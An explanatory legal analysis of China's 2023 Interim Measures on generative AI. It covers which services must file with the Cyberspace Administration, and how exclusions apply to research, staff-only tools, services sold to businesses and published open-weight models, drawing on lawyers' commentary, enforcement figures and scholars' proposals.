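# What China's generative AI filing rules leave out: research, enterprise use and open-weight models

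## The filing duty and the conditions that trigger it

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are China's main regulation on AI services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. Seven national bodies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. The lead body was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator. The other six were the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security.

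Some services covered by the Interim Measures must complete a filing (备案). The provider assesses the security of its service and submits the service for review, and the CAC gives it a number and adds it to a public list. Whether a provider has to file depends on what it offers and to whom, so a laboratory experiment or a company's internal tool can fall outside the duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a developer who only publishes a model's trained parameters.

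China has no general AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a law-firm overview from 2026, describes a series of narrow rules, each written for one technology as it emerged: recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media in 2023, then generative AI. The official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias as the reasons for the generative AI rules. The later rules borrow heavily from the earlier ones, and both the filing procedure and the test for who must file come from older regulations.

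### The chain of conditions

Three articles of the official text, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), determine who has to file. Article 2 sets the scope, Article 17 contains the duty and Article 22 defines the terms. The duty arises only if the conditions in all three are met. The English wording below is China Law Translate's, as reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI rules.

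1. The system uses generative AI technology. Article 22 defines this as models and related technologies with "the ability to generate content such as texts, images, audio, or video".
2. An organisation or a person uses the technology to provide a service. Article 22 includes anyone who does so "through programmable interfaces and other means", so a company that lets developers call its model through an API (a programming interface) can be a provider without having an app of its own.
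3. The service goes to the public. Article 2 also puts this the other way round: the rules do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".
4. That public is in mainland China. The provider may be anywhere. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other bodies to take technical measures against it.
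5. The service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the words of Article 17.

The Interim Measures apply only to systems that meet all of the first four conditions. A service that meets those four but not the public-opinion test in Article 17 is exempt from the security assessment and the filing, but must still follow the rest of the measures.

If a firm builds a drafting assistant that only its own staff can use, the Interim Measures impose no duties on the firm. If it opens the assistant to anyone in mainland China, and the regulator accepts that the tool has no bearing on public opinion, the firm still need not file. But it must use lawfully sourced training data and base models (Article 7), label generated images and video (Article 12), stop illegal output and report it (Article 14), run a complaints channel (Article 15) and explain its training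 data and algorithms to inspectors on request (Article 19). Even the staff-only version is subject to China's general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information where their conditions are met.

The Interim Measures do not define "the public". 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis that the law firm Han Kun published a week after the rules took effect, treated consumer apps as the clear case and said that whether a product sold to businesses counts depends on how the customer uses it. They also warned that a test version is not automatically exempt, because the regulator may conclude that a service with enough testers has already reached the public. A company that wraps a third party's system and offers it to mainland customers can also count as the provider.

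### How far the public-opinion test reaches

The phrase in Article 17 comes from rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2018 for internet services in general. According to the China Media Project, those rules targeted services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

*Translation* (Creemers, 2018), an English version of the 2018 rules with a short commentary, contains the only official description of what the phrase covers. The first heading lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-apps. The second is a catch-all for other services that give the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can move people to "engage in specific activities". Most of the listed services let people address one another or a crowd,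 so a chatbot that answers one user at a time does not obviously belong among them. It would probably have to qualify under "information sharing" or the catch-all.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the two earlier sets of rules on algorithms and synthetic media explain the phrase further. 解 and 赵 reported that in practice it should be read broadly. A service might meet the test if its direct or indirect audience is fairly open and consists of unspecified users, or if it has functions for commenting, messaging or posting. If this reading is right, the public-opinion test adds little to the requirement that a service be public, because almost any app that anyone can download has an open audience of unspecified users. A public service could in theory fail only the Article 17 test, but it is hard to name a mainstream product that clearly would.

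解 and 赵 were writing from what they called limited experience, in the first days of the regime. What the CAC has accepted since then fits their reading. In July 2026 it published filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, among them Apple Intelligence, as 第一财经's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported. A feature on a handset is a long way from a web forum. (The same entries show that a "service" need not be a chatbot in the cloud.)

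However, a filing does not prove that the provider was obliged to make it. Many local governments pay for completed filings, so a company unsure whether it meets the test has good reason to file anyway. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, an unofficial compliance guide by 崔, 范 and colleagues, lists dozens of these schemes, including one-off payments of 1 million yuan in Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area and in the city of Jiaxing.

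None of these texts sets a user threshold. The 2018 rules require a new security assessment when a "markedly increasing" user base changes a service's influence on public opinion, but they give no number. By contrast, the separate rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, require a security assessment report from services with 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). Those figures apply only under the companion rules, so the provider of a small chatbot cannot rely on them to avoid filing under the Interim Measures.

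A service's size does affect its risk of being caught. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, wrote in their chapter *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC may take down unfiled public services, particularly those with many users or illegal output.

### Three procedures with similar names

Article 17 mentions a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and an entry in the algorithm registry that the 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules set up. It does not name the separate filing for generative AI services, which the CAC runs as part of implementing the Interim Measures. There is also a lighter procedure for apps built on other companies' models, so a provider faces three procedures that are easy to confuse.

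| Procedure | Who must do it | Office | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing (备案) | Provider of a public generative AI service that meets the public-opinion test and runs on the provider's own or a substantially modified model | Provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC, which completes the filing | A chatbot built on the company's own model |
| Application registration (登记) | Provider of a public application that meets the same test and directly calls an already filed model | Local cyberspace office | A travel app whose assistant calls a filed model through an API |
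| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Provider of a service that meets the test and uses an algorithm to recommend, rank, filter, schedule or generate content | National CAC, through an online system | A news feed or a search ranking |

*Filing* is the most demanding of the three. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. The provider gets the form from the provincial cyberspace office, assesses its own service and prepares a package that includes a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules staff followed to label the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its additional content moderation, so reviewers can compare how the model behaves. The provincial office checks the papers, tests the service and, if satisfied, sends the case to the national CAC for a second review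 of the documents and the technology. A service that fails at the provincial stage can return after changes to the papers or the model, but one that fails at the national stage has to start again.

These steps look more like an approval, since a service can fail them, although the word 备案 suggests that a company simply puts something on record.

*Application registration* requires less than filing. The underlying model has already passed review, and the Guangzhou guide exempts the applicant from submitting a security assessment report. According to 崔 and colleagues, the core of the submission is information about the provider and the filed service that the application calls.

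The 2022 rules require *algorithm filing* within ten working days after a service begins, whereas The Legal 500 describes the procedures for generative AI as something to complete before launch. The two filings also overlap. Yin and colleagues give an example of "dual filing" in which a product's generative model goes through generative AI filing and its search and ranking algorithms go through algorithm filing. But in the same passage they say that generative algorithms also belong in the algorithm registry, and 解 and 赵 note that the registry has a category for generation and synthesis. A company with a chatbot is therefore safer assuming that it needs both filings.

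Once a generative AI application is online, its provider should display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, prominently or on the product's details page. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 allows regulators to warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious. Enforcement has increased recently, and The Legal 500 reports that a nationwide CAC campaign in April 2026 targeted missing filings, among other violations.

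### The size of the register, and what it leaves out

The CAC publishes running totals of filings and registrations. Its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Total filings rose by about two-thirds in ten months, and total registrations more than doubled.

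New filings rose slightly, from 120 in May and June to 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October, while new registrations went from 68 to 133 to 224. The earlier numbers come from 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). So most of the recent growth in the register consists of products that call a model somebody has already filed.

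These totals count the services that have been through the procedures, and are a poor guide to how much generative AI China develops or uses. A university's unreleased model, a bank's assistant for its own staff and an app offered only to customers abroad may all be lawfully absent, and the lists do not show how many such systems exist. A service may also be absent because its provider has an application pending or is ignoring the duty, so absence does not prove an exemption.

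Each entry on the list concerns a service, so it does not settle the status of model weights that the same company publishes for anyone to download. DeepSeek, which publishes such weights, was already among the 346 services filed as of 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

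## Research, in-house use and services sold to businesses

The third paragraph of Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It lists industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and "relevant professional institutions", and ends with "and so on".

The list in the third paragraph of Article 2 mostly spells out what the first paragraph implies. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a client briefing, pointed out that the first paragraph already confines the rules to services for the public. Anyone who doesn't serve the public is therefore outside them, whether or not they belong to a listed type of body. PwC called the wording "insufficiently precise" and guessed that the list might leave room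 for later rules on particular kinds of institution. A hobbyist who runs a model at home is not an institution, but is outside the rules for the same reason as a university. The hard question is who counts as the public.

### How the exclusion came about

The draft that the CAC published for comment on 11 April 2023 applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to provide services to the public in China. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai Peng, 2023), a side-by-side comparison for the law firm Zhong Lun, shows that the final version drops the word "develop" and adds the exclusion.

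Because the draft also mentioned the public, it is unclear whether it would have covered a laboratory that never released anything. But it had no clause exempting such laboratories, and some of its duties applied to early stages of development. It would have made providers responsible for the legality of their pre-training data and required them to guarantee that the data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The Japanese discussion paper *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) describes the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service, and the July text as a sharp turn towards innovation.

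Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, attributed the CAC's retreat to public comments on the draft. They wrote that developers would have a much lighter compliance burden while building a model, and that companies could use generative AI internally, for instance to work more efficiently, with less worry about the rules. Their explanation is not official, but other edits are consistent with it. The final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress among its legal bases, and it drops a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan proposed in the draft.

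The exclusion ends when the developer starts offering a service to the public. Articles 7 and 8 regulate how a provider handles training data and how it labels data during research and development. A laboratory that launches a chatbot after two years of private work will have to account for data it collected before the rules applied to it, so a team that might launch later has good reason to keep records from the start.

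### Who counts as the public

The Interim Measures do not define "the public", so the table widens the audience step by step to show when the filing rules apply. "Usually" means that they apply only if the service also meets the public-opinion test, which most open services probably do.

| Case | What decides it | Filing or registration? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own researchers test its model | No service to the public | No | Firm |
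| A university chatbot for one department | No service to the public | No | Firm |
| The same chatbot for the whole campus | Whether students and staff are "the public" | Probably not | Fairly firm, but without an official ruling |
| The same chatbot for outsiders | Service to the public | Usually | Firm if anyone can use it |
| A company assistant for staff only | No service to the public | No | Firm |
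| The same assistant for consumers | Service to the public | Usually | Firm |
| An API sold only to companies | Whether the customers, or the people they serve, are "the public" | Depends on the customers | Unsettled |
| An app offered only abroad | No public in mainland China | No | Firm, if mainland users really cannot get it |

Test versions of a model have no automatic exemption, so a laboratory that invites strangers to try one may be covered by the rules. According to 崔 and colleagues, the rules apply when the testers are unspecified members of the public. An open sign-up page would probably bring the model under the rules, but a trial with twenty recruited testers who sign an agreement probably would not.

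A campus chatbot is harder to classify as in-house or public, because a large university may have tens of thousands of students, who are not employees. Peking University's registration form for campus AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), records the facts that would decide this. Project leaders tick whether the service is for its developers only, the department, the campus, or also outsiders. They also state how people reach it from the campus network and from the public internet, whether the base model has a filing, and whether they expect fewer than 100 users, up to 1,000, or more.

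The form attaches no filing duty to any of these answers, and it is a university document, not a CAC ruling. Still, its four groups are a sensible way to divide the problem. Students and staff form a closed group that a stranger cannot join by signing up, and Article 2 expressly mentions educational institutions that apply the technology. A campus-wide chatbot is therefore probably outside the rules, even if it has a great many users. A careful administrator would worry about access, because outsiders can use a chatbot that is on the open internet without a campus login, whatever its intended audience.

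In *企业AI备案了吗？*, 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, first distinguish companies that use AI from companies that provide it. A company is a user if its employees draft and translate with somebody else's chatbot. If it runs a question-and-answer tool in a closed environment for its own staff, it is in principle still not serving the public. Its position can change once it puts the same function into its own app, website or online software and lets outside users generate text or images there, because those users deal with the company's product and not with the firm behind the model.

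The rules do not cover a Chinese developer whose app serves only users abroad, such as in Brazil, because Article 2 concerns services to the public within mainland China. Article 2 does not specify how thoroughly a provider must keep mainland users out, but a developer that sells abroad and still accepts mainland phone numbers and payments would have a weak claim to the exclusion.

According to Duan and colleagues, however, a Chinese company that embeds a foreign generative AI service in a product for the domestic public must comply with the Interim Measures, and regulators may punish it under Article 21 if it doesn't. Complying may be difficult. In *企业使用者视角下*, another Han Kun commentary, 李 (2025) observes that black-box foreign models do not yet have a mature route through assessment and filing. The in-house exclusion is therefore more useful to a company that wants to use a foreign model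 than to one that can choose a filed Chinese model, although sending data abroad raises other problems.

### Services sold to businesses

Services sold to businesses are the least settled of these cases. The rules can be read in two ways for a company that trains a model and sells API access only to other companies.

On the narrower reading, the supplier's customers are identified businesses under contract, not the public, so it need not file. PwC comes close to this view. It read the draft as covering both direct and indirect service to the domestic public, and the final text as covering only direct service. Neither version of Article 2 contains the word "directly". PwC's reading is a reasonable inference from the changes, but a supplier cannot cite it to an inspector as a rule.

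The wider reading relies on Article 22, under which a provider includes anyone who supplies a generative AI service through an API. Article 2 defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public in mainland China, so Article 22 covers a company that serves the public through an API but does not make every API customer a member of the public. For the wider reading to cover a supplier that sells only to businesses, the people who use those businesses' products must also count as the supplier's own public.

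李 would decide this case by case, looking at who the audience is, how the supplier delivers the service and how widely the output might spread. Suppose an insurer and a shopping site sign the same contract to use one supplier's API. The insurer's claims staff use it to summarise medical reports, so its use is closed. The shopping site uses it for a chatbot that answers any visitor, so the model's output reaches the public. A supplier therefore has to know what its customers are building to know its own position under the rules.

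A supplier that wants customers with public products has a commercial reason to file, whatever the correct reading of Article 2. The shopping site is itself a provider, and it can use the lighter application registration only if the model it calls already has a filing. Otherwise, the site faces the full procedure for a model it did not build and may know little about. 崔 and colleagues advise companies to prefer filed base models and to ask suppliers for proof of compliance.

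A supplier that escapes the generative AI filing may still need an algorithm filing. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, an undated article by 王 and 杨 from the law firm Guantao, lists four groups that must make one, including firms that give technical support to synthetic-media services. These firms have a separate role in the registry and describe how they deliver their technology, whereas ordinary providers describe their product. The Interim Measures have no equivalent role. This lends some support to the narrower reading, because the CAC had shown only months earlier that it could name technical suppliers when it wanted to regulate them.

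Nearly all of this is advisers' opinion. The official material consists of the articles of the rules and some procedural guidance. It is hard to find a published answer from a local cyberspace office on services sold only to businesses. The Guangzhou city government's guide does not mention such services, but it lists a telephone number for filing enquiries in Guangdong province.

Based on the wording alone, the narrower reading is stronger when every customer uses the tool only in-house. A supplier whose customers offer the model to the public would take a real risk by not filing.

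### The 2026 enforcement campaign

The CAC began a nationwide campaign against misuse of AI applications (清朗·整治AI应用乱象) in April 2026. Its first-phase targets included missing filings and registrations, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. According to CAC results published on 6 July in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), regulators had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of content, penalised more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

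These figures cover every kind of violation, and the CAC gave no separate count for missing filings, so it is unclear how many of the 14,000 products were unfiled services. According to the statement, Huawei also added a special check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, which may matter more to developers than the totals. Such a check can stop an unfiled app before any inspector sees it, but it does not affect an internal tool that never goes through a store.

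The second phase covered other problems, which 工人日报's *网信部门持续开展行动整治AI应用乱象* (2026) lists as false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that regulators had removed 5.61 million pieces of content since the campaign began. This September figure is lower than the July one, so they cannot both be running totals of the same thing. The September figure may cover only the second phase.

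Smaller enforcement actions from 2025, collected by 崔 and colleagues, are more informative about filing. In Jiangsu province, regulators found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without a filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply. In Zhejiang, an app that swapped faces in photos and videos was removed from distribution after skipping its security assessment. In Shanghai, three websites restored AI functions that the regulator had made them take down, again without an assessment. The city's cyberspace office opened penalty cases against them, its first under the Interim Measures. Regulators usually seem to order compliance first and penalize those who ignore the order. All of these cases concern websites and apps, and none involves a staff-only tool or a research model.

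The lawyers 朱 and 吕 describe a company that built a question-and-answer function into its product by calling the API of a filed model, and mistakenly assumed that the model's filing covered the product too. During an inspection, a local cyberspace office treated the product as a generative AI application for the public and told the company to complete the appropriate procedure and correct the problem. The lawyers do not name the company, the place or any penalty, so outsiders cannot check the account, but it is consistent with the CAC's notices on application registration.

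The company was mistaken about which procedure applied. The exclusion did not cover its product because the product was open to the public. A business that offered the same function only to its own staff would not have needed the registration.

### Duties that remain

China's general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information still apply to systems that the Interim Measures leave out. For most companies, the practical problem is what employees type into an AI tool. 朱 and 吕 mention customer records, contracts, CVs and trade secrets. If a personnel department pastes applicants' CVs into an assistant that runs on another company's servers, it has to consider whether this use of the data has a legal basis, what it has told the applicants and what the supplier may do with the text. If the servers are abroad, the rules on cross-border transfers also apply. Complying with these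 laws does not require a generative AI filing, but it may take more work than registering an application would.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. According to 李, they do not require labels on content that stays inside an organisation. She still recommends keeping a record of such content, in case it leaks or someone misuses it, and checking for labels before releasing any of it. For example, a picture that a designer makes with a staff-only tool needs no label in an internal presentation, but it may need one if the marketing team posts it online.

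Some sectors also have their own rules. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a CAC guide translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, encourages government offices to use AI models for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. It also warns against adopting models carelessly and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as the offices above them. A county office may therefore have limited freedom to choose the model for a staff-only assistant, even if it does not have to file.

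## Whether publishing model weights counts as offering a service

The Interim Measures regulate services, and a file of model weights is not obviously a service. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. They generate nothing until somebody loads them into software and runs them, and the developer usually doesn't know who does. But a person who downloads a good open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can produce much the same text as the user of a public chatbot, without the filters the chatbot's provider has to maintain.

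The CAC does not appear to have published any statement on whether releasing weights, by itself, requires a filing. The nearest substitute is an article in *Science* by a team under Zhu Yue, a law scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, which Xinhua summarises in *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). According to the summary, China's system has exemptions for open source and research, so developers can release a model without filing if they do so on GitHub or Hugging Face, two platforms for sharing code and models.

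Zhu and colleagues described this as a feature of the current system, not as a proposed reform. But no article of the Interim Measures contains an open-source exemption, so their description is an interpretation of the rules' scope, and a report by the state news agency does not make it a ruling. The interpretation may well be right, but at least one author works for a company with a stake in the answer. Fu Hongyu directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, according to the newsletter China Policy. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025), an article from a cryptocurrency news site, puts DeepSeek researchers among the authors too. Both companies publish weights.

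### The argument from the wording

The argument that publication alone needs no filing goes like this:

1. Article 17 imposes the filing duty on providers of generative AI services, not on everyone who makes a model.
2. A provider uses generative AI to supply content to the public, through an app, an API or something similar.
3. A developer who uploads weights and does nothing else receives no prompts and generates no content for anyone.
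4. That developer is therefore not a provider and has nothing to file.

Everyone agrees that uploading weights does not itself generate content, but there is disagreement about whether the definition of a provider covers the uploader. A provider's duties suggest that it does not. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, calls for providers to screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, employ monitoring staff and keep backups so that the service can continue. An uploader cannot do most of this, so if publishing weights counted as a service, every publisher would be in breach of its duties from the first download. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nobody can recall weights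 after publication, and that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where modified copies go.

### The argument from the effect

The opposing argument is that publishing weights does count as offering a service, because of what the public can then do with them. Article 22 covers provision through APIs "and other means", which could include a download page. If anyone in mainland China can download the model and generate text with it, the developer has given the public a generative capability, and the text may affect public opinion just as a chatbot's would. A narrower reading would also let a company avoid filing by giving customers the model instead of access to it.

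The phone-based filings are the best evidence for this view. On 23 September 2026 the CAC announced that three more services that run on mobile phones had completed filing under the Interim Measures, according to 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). They joined the seven from July, provided by Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) called the procedure a key regulatory hurdle to bringing such features to market. So running a model on the user's device does not by itself remove the filing duty.

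YOYO Claw, the only September service that the announcement named, is an agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) from the electronics company Honor. 思瀚 (2026), in *荣耀发布自研龙虾AI智能体YOYO Claw技术 解决“龙虾”AI使用三大痛点*, reported at its launch on laptops in April that it completes simple tasks on the device. This implies that harder tasks go to a server, so YOYO Claw is only a partial example of a service that runs locally. The national standard is clearer evidence because it has a clause for models on devices. Under that clause, the provider must activate the service through official channels at first use, check output against keyword lists on the device, keep safety logs and send updates when the device is online.

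That clause also explains why a phone assistant differs from a weight file. A phone maker supplies the interface and stays connected to the product after the sale, so it can update the filters or patch the model. A developer who posts weights has no such connection to the people who download them.

Hardware limits weaken the argument from effect a little further. A senior engineer at the Chinese AI company Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten national security. But this applies only to the largest models, since many smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop.

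For weights published on their own, the argument from the wording is stronger, and practice seems consistent with it. ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform, hosts around 170,000 models, according to China Policy, while the CAC's list has only 1,245 filed services. Many of these models may be variants of one another or generate no content, but the gap is so wide that the CAC can hardly be enforcing a filing requirement for every upload.

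The difficult cases lie between publishing weights alone and running a hosted service. Suppose a developer publishes an installer that bundles the weights with a chat window and updates itself. The user's laptop does all the computing, but the product looks a lot like a phone assistant, so its developer would be unwise to rely on the argument that publishing weights is not offering a service.

### Four actors around one model

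A single open-weight model can pass through several hands, and the answer depends on what each person or company does with it.

| Actor | Example | Filing or registration? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who uploads weights | A start-up posts a model for download | Probably not for the upload alone |
| Platform that hosts files | A model-sharing site stores the start-up's file | Probably not for storage alone |
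| Company that runs the model for users | A travel site answers visitors' questions with it | Usually |
| Person who runs it privately | A student uses it on a laptop at home | No |

One company may have more than one of these roles. If the start-up adds a page where any visitor can try the model, it generates content for the public and probably becomes a provider, even though the download itself needs no filing. The same goes for a hosting platform that offers to run the models it stores.

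A platform that only stores files has other duties. According to China Policy, the CAC's enforcement campaigns now extend to open-source communities, and regulators can penalise hosts that fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. A host may therefore have to remove a model that its developer did not have to file.

Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a copyright ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court against the operator of a LoRA model site that did more than store files. LoRA models are small add-ons that steer an image model towards a particular style or character. Users of the site had generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman that closely resembled images the plaintiff held exclusive rights to.

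The court held the operator liable for contributory infringement. It classed the operator as a generative AI service provider and found that it had breached the Interim Measures and the rules on synthetic media by not doing enough to prevent infringement. Three facts counted against the operator: it served end users directly, had adapted an open-source model for specific uses, and earned money from the results.

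The ruling is only indirectly relevant to filing. The court was deciding whether the operator had taken enough care over copyright, and a company can owe that kind of care without meeting the public-opinion test in Article 17. Users were also generating pictures through the platform's own service, so the case does not settle the legal position of a site that only stores add-ons, or of whoever published the underlying model. It does suggest that using an open-source base model does not exempt a company from a provider's responsibilities.

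### Running an open model for the public

The travel site in the table is in a clearer position than the start-up whose model it uses. It generates answers for the public, so it is a provider no matter who trained the model. Like the shopping site that buys API access, it needs a full filing if the model has none and the site meets the public-opinion test.

A site can find it hard to complete a full filing for somebody else's model. It can test the model's answers, but the assessment also covers the training data. Under the national standard's methods, assessors manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Developers often publish weights without the training data, which leaves the site with nothing to sample.

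It is less clear whether registration is enough when the developer already has a filed chatbot and the travel site runs the published weights of the same model on its own servers. Under the Guangzhou guide, registration covers services that directly call a filed model's capabilities through an API "or other means" (或其他方式), which could include running a downloaded copy. However, the CAC reviewed the developer's service along with its filters, and the travel site's copy may have none of them. A careful company would ask its provincial cyberspace office before relying on registration.

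#### How much fine-tuning is too much

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. If the travel site only gives a filed model written instructions and a list of hotels to consult, it is still calling that model directly. If it fine-tunes the model on millions of customer conversations, it is probably running a substantially modified model that needs its own filing. No published rule sets a threshold, such as a number of examples, a share of weights changed or an amount of computing power, above which the site must file rather than register.

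One reason is that Article 17 doesn't distinguish between original and borrowed models. The distinction comes from notices by the CAC and local offices, which refer to "directly" calling a filed model without defining how much a company may change it. A good numerical limit would also be hard to choose, because even the small add-on files in the Ultraman case could make a general image model produce one particular character.

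The boundary is also unclear from actual filings. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced that the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant had completed national filing, although it uses the Skylark model from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. The announcement does not say whether Mercedes-Benz had fine-tuned Skylark. The company may have changed the model enough to need a filing, or chosen the heavier procedure to be safe.

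#### Two technical documents, two approaches

The official technical documents differ on whether a company may build on an unfiled model. TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, requires anyone who bases a service on a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) to use one that has been filed. The document is not a law, but it instructs providers to assess themselves against its clauses when they file and to submit the results.

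Read strictly, this rules out a public service built on an unfiled open model, even if the company is willing to file the service itself. The assessment procedure is somewhat more flexible. A provider that does not meet a clause must explain why and can try to prove that other measures achieve the same level of safety. It is hard to see what would be equivalent to a filing, though a thorough test of the model might come close.

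The 2025 national standard has no such clause. The Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, with effect from 1 November. A translator's note says its drafters worked from the 2024 document, so they probably left the clause out on purpose. They kept a recommendation that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and added a requirement to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. That requirement matters to a company running weights from a developer it doesn't know.

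| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Third party's foundation model | Must have a filing | No such requirement |
| Disclosure of the foundation model | Recommended | Recommended |
| Regular checks for backdoors | Not listed | Required |
| Models running on devices | No separate clause | Separate clause |

The omission may mean that the authorities now accept unfiled base models if the finished service passes its tests. Or the drafters may have thought that filing status was a matter for administrators rather than a technical standard. The new standard's reference list does not mention TC260-003, so it doesn't show whether reviewers still apply the old clause. Until a cyberspace office confirms that they don't, an unfiled model remains a risky base for a public product.

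### Proposals for open models

Chinese scholars have suggested several ways of regulating open models more explicitly. None of these proposals is law.

The best-known draft is the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, written by a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It is independent research, and Cheung and Wang note that neither the legislature nor the cabinet commissioned it. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, examined version 3.0, from June 2025. Article 83 of that version would free people from legal liability if they share code modules for AI development openly and for free, and clearly disclose the modules' functions and risks. Someone who releases a whole AI system on the same terms could have their liability reduced or waived, but only if they show they have a compliance framework that meets national standards.

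This would help a developer after something has gone wrong, but it would not exempt them from filing. Weights released alone might not qualify, because under the draft's definition of open-source AI, they should come with suitable training data, full descriptions of the parameters or safety documents, depending on the system. Kazeeva observes that terms such as "free and open-source" remain unclear.

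Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a stricter scheme in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Chen would divide open-source technology into three tiers. Basic and general-purpose technology would require a filing, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security. Because even the lowest tier would require a filing, the scheme could burden developers of ordinary open models more than the prevailing interpretation of the Interim Measures does.

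Huang Li, another scholar, would ban publishing a few models and leave most alone. Under Huang's negative list, developers could not publish weights that would help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second category is harder to define, because a model that helps a programmer find bugs may also help an attacker find them. Taken literally, the rule could cover many strong coding models.

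Fu, the Alibaba researcher who co-wrote the *Science* article, prefers lighter rules. China Policy reports that Fu would classify open-source AI by risk and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. This fits the way open models circulate better than a single duty on whoever uploads the weights, but it would need rules on what each party must do, and those do not yet exist.

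### Tolerance without a settled policy

Developers have meanwhile kept publishing strong models. The start-up Moonshot AI uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, ten days after Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating the speech as a blanket endorsement, since Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The government could have stopped Kimi K3 and similar releases by legal or other means. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable but have not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

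Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. A serious cyber threat to Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen, seems more likely to do so. Even then, officials might require developers to remove dangerous training data or strengthen refusals before banning open releases.

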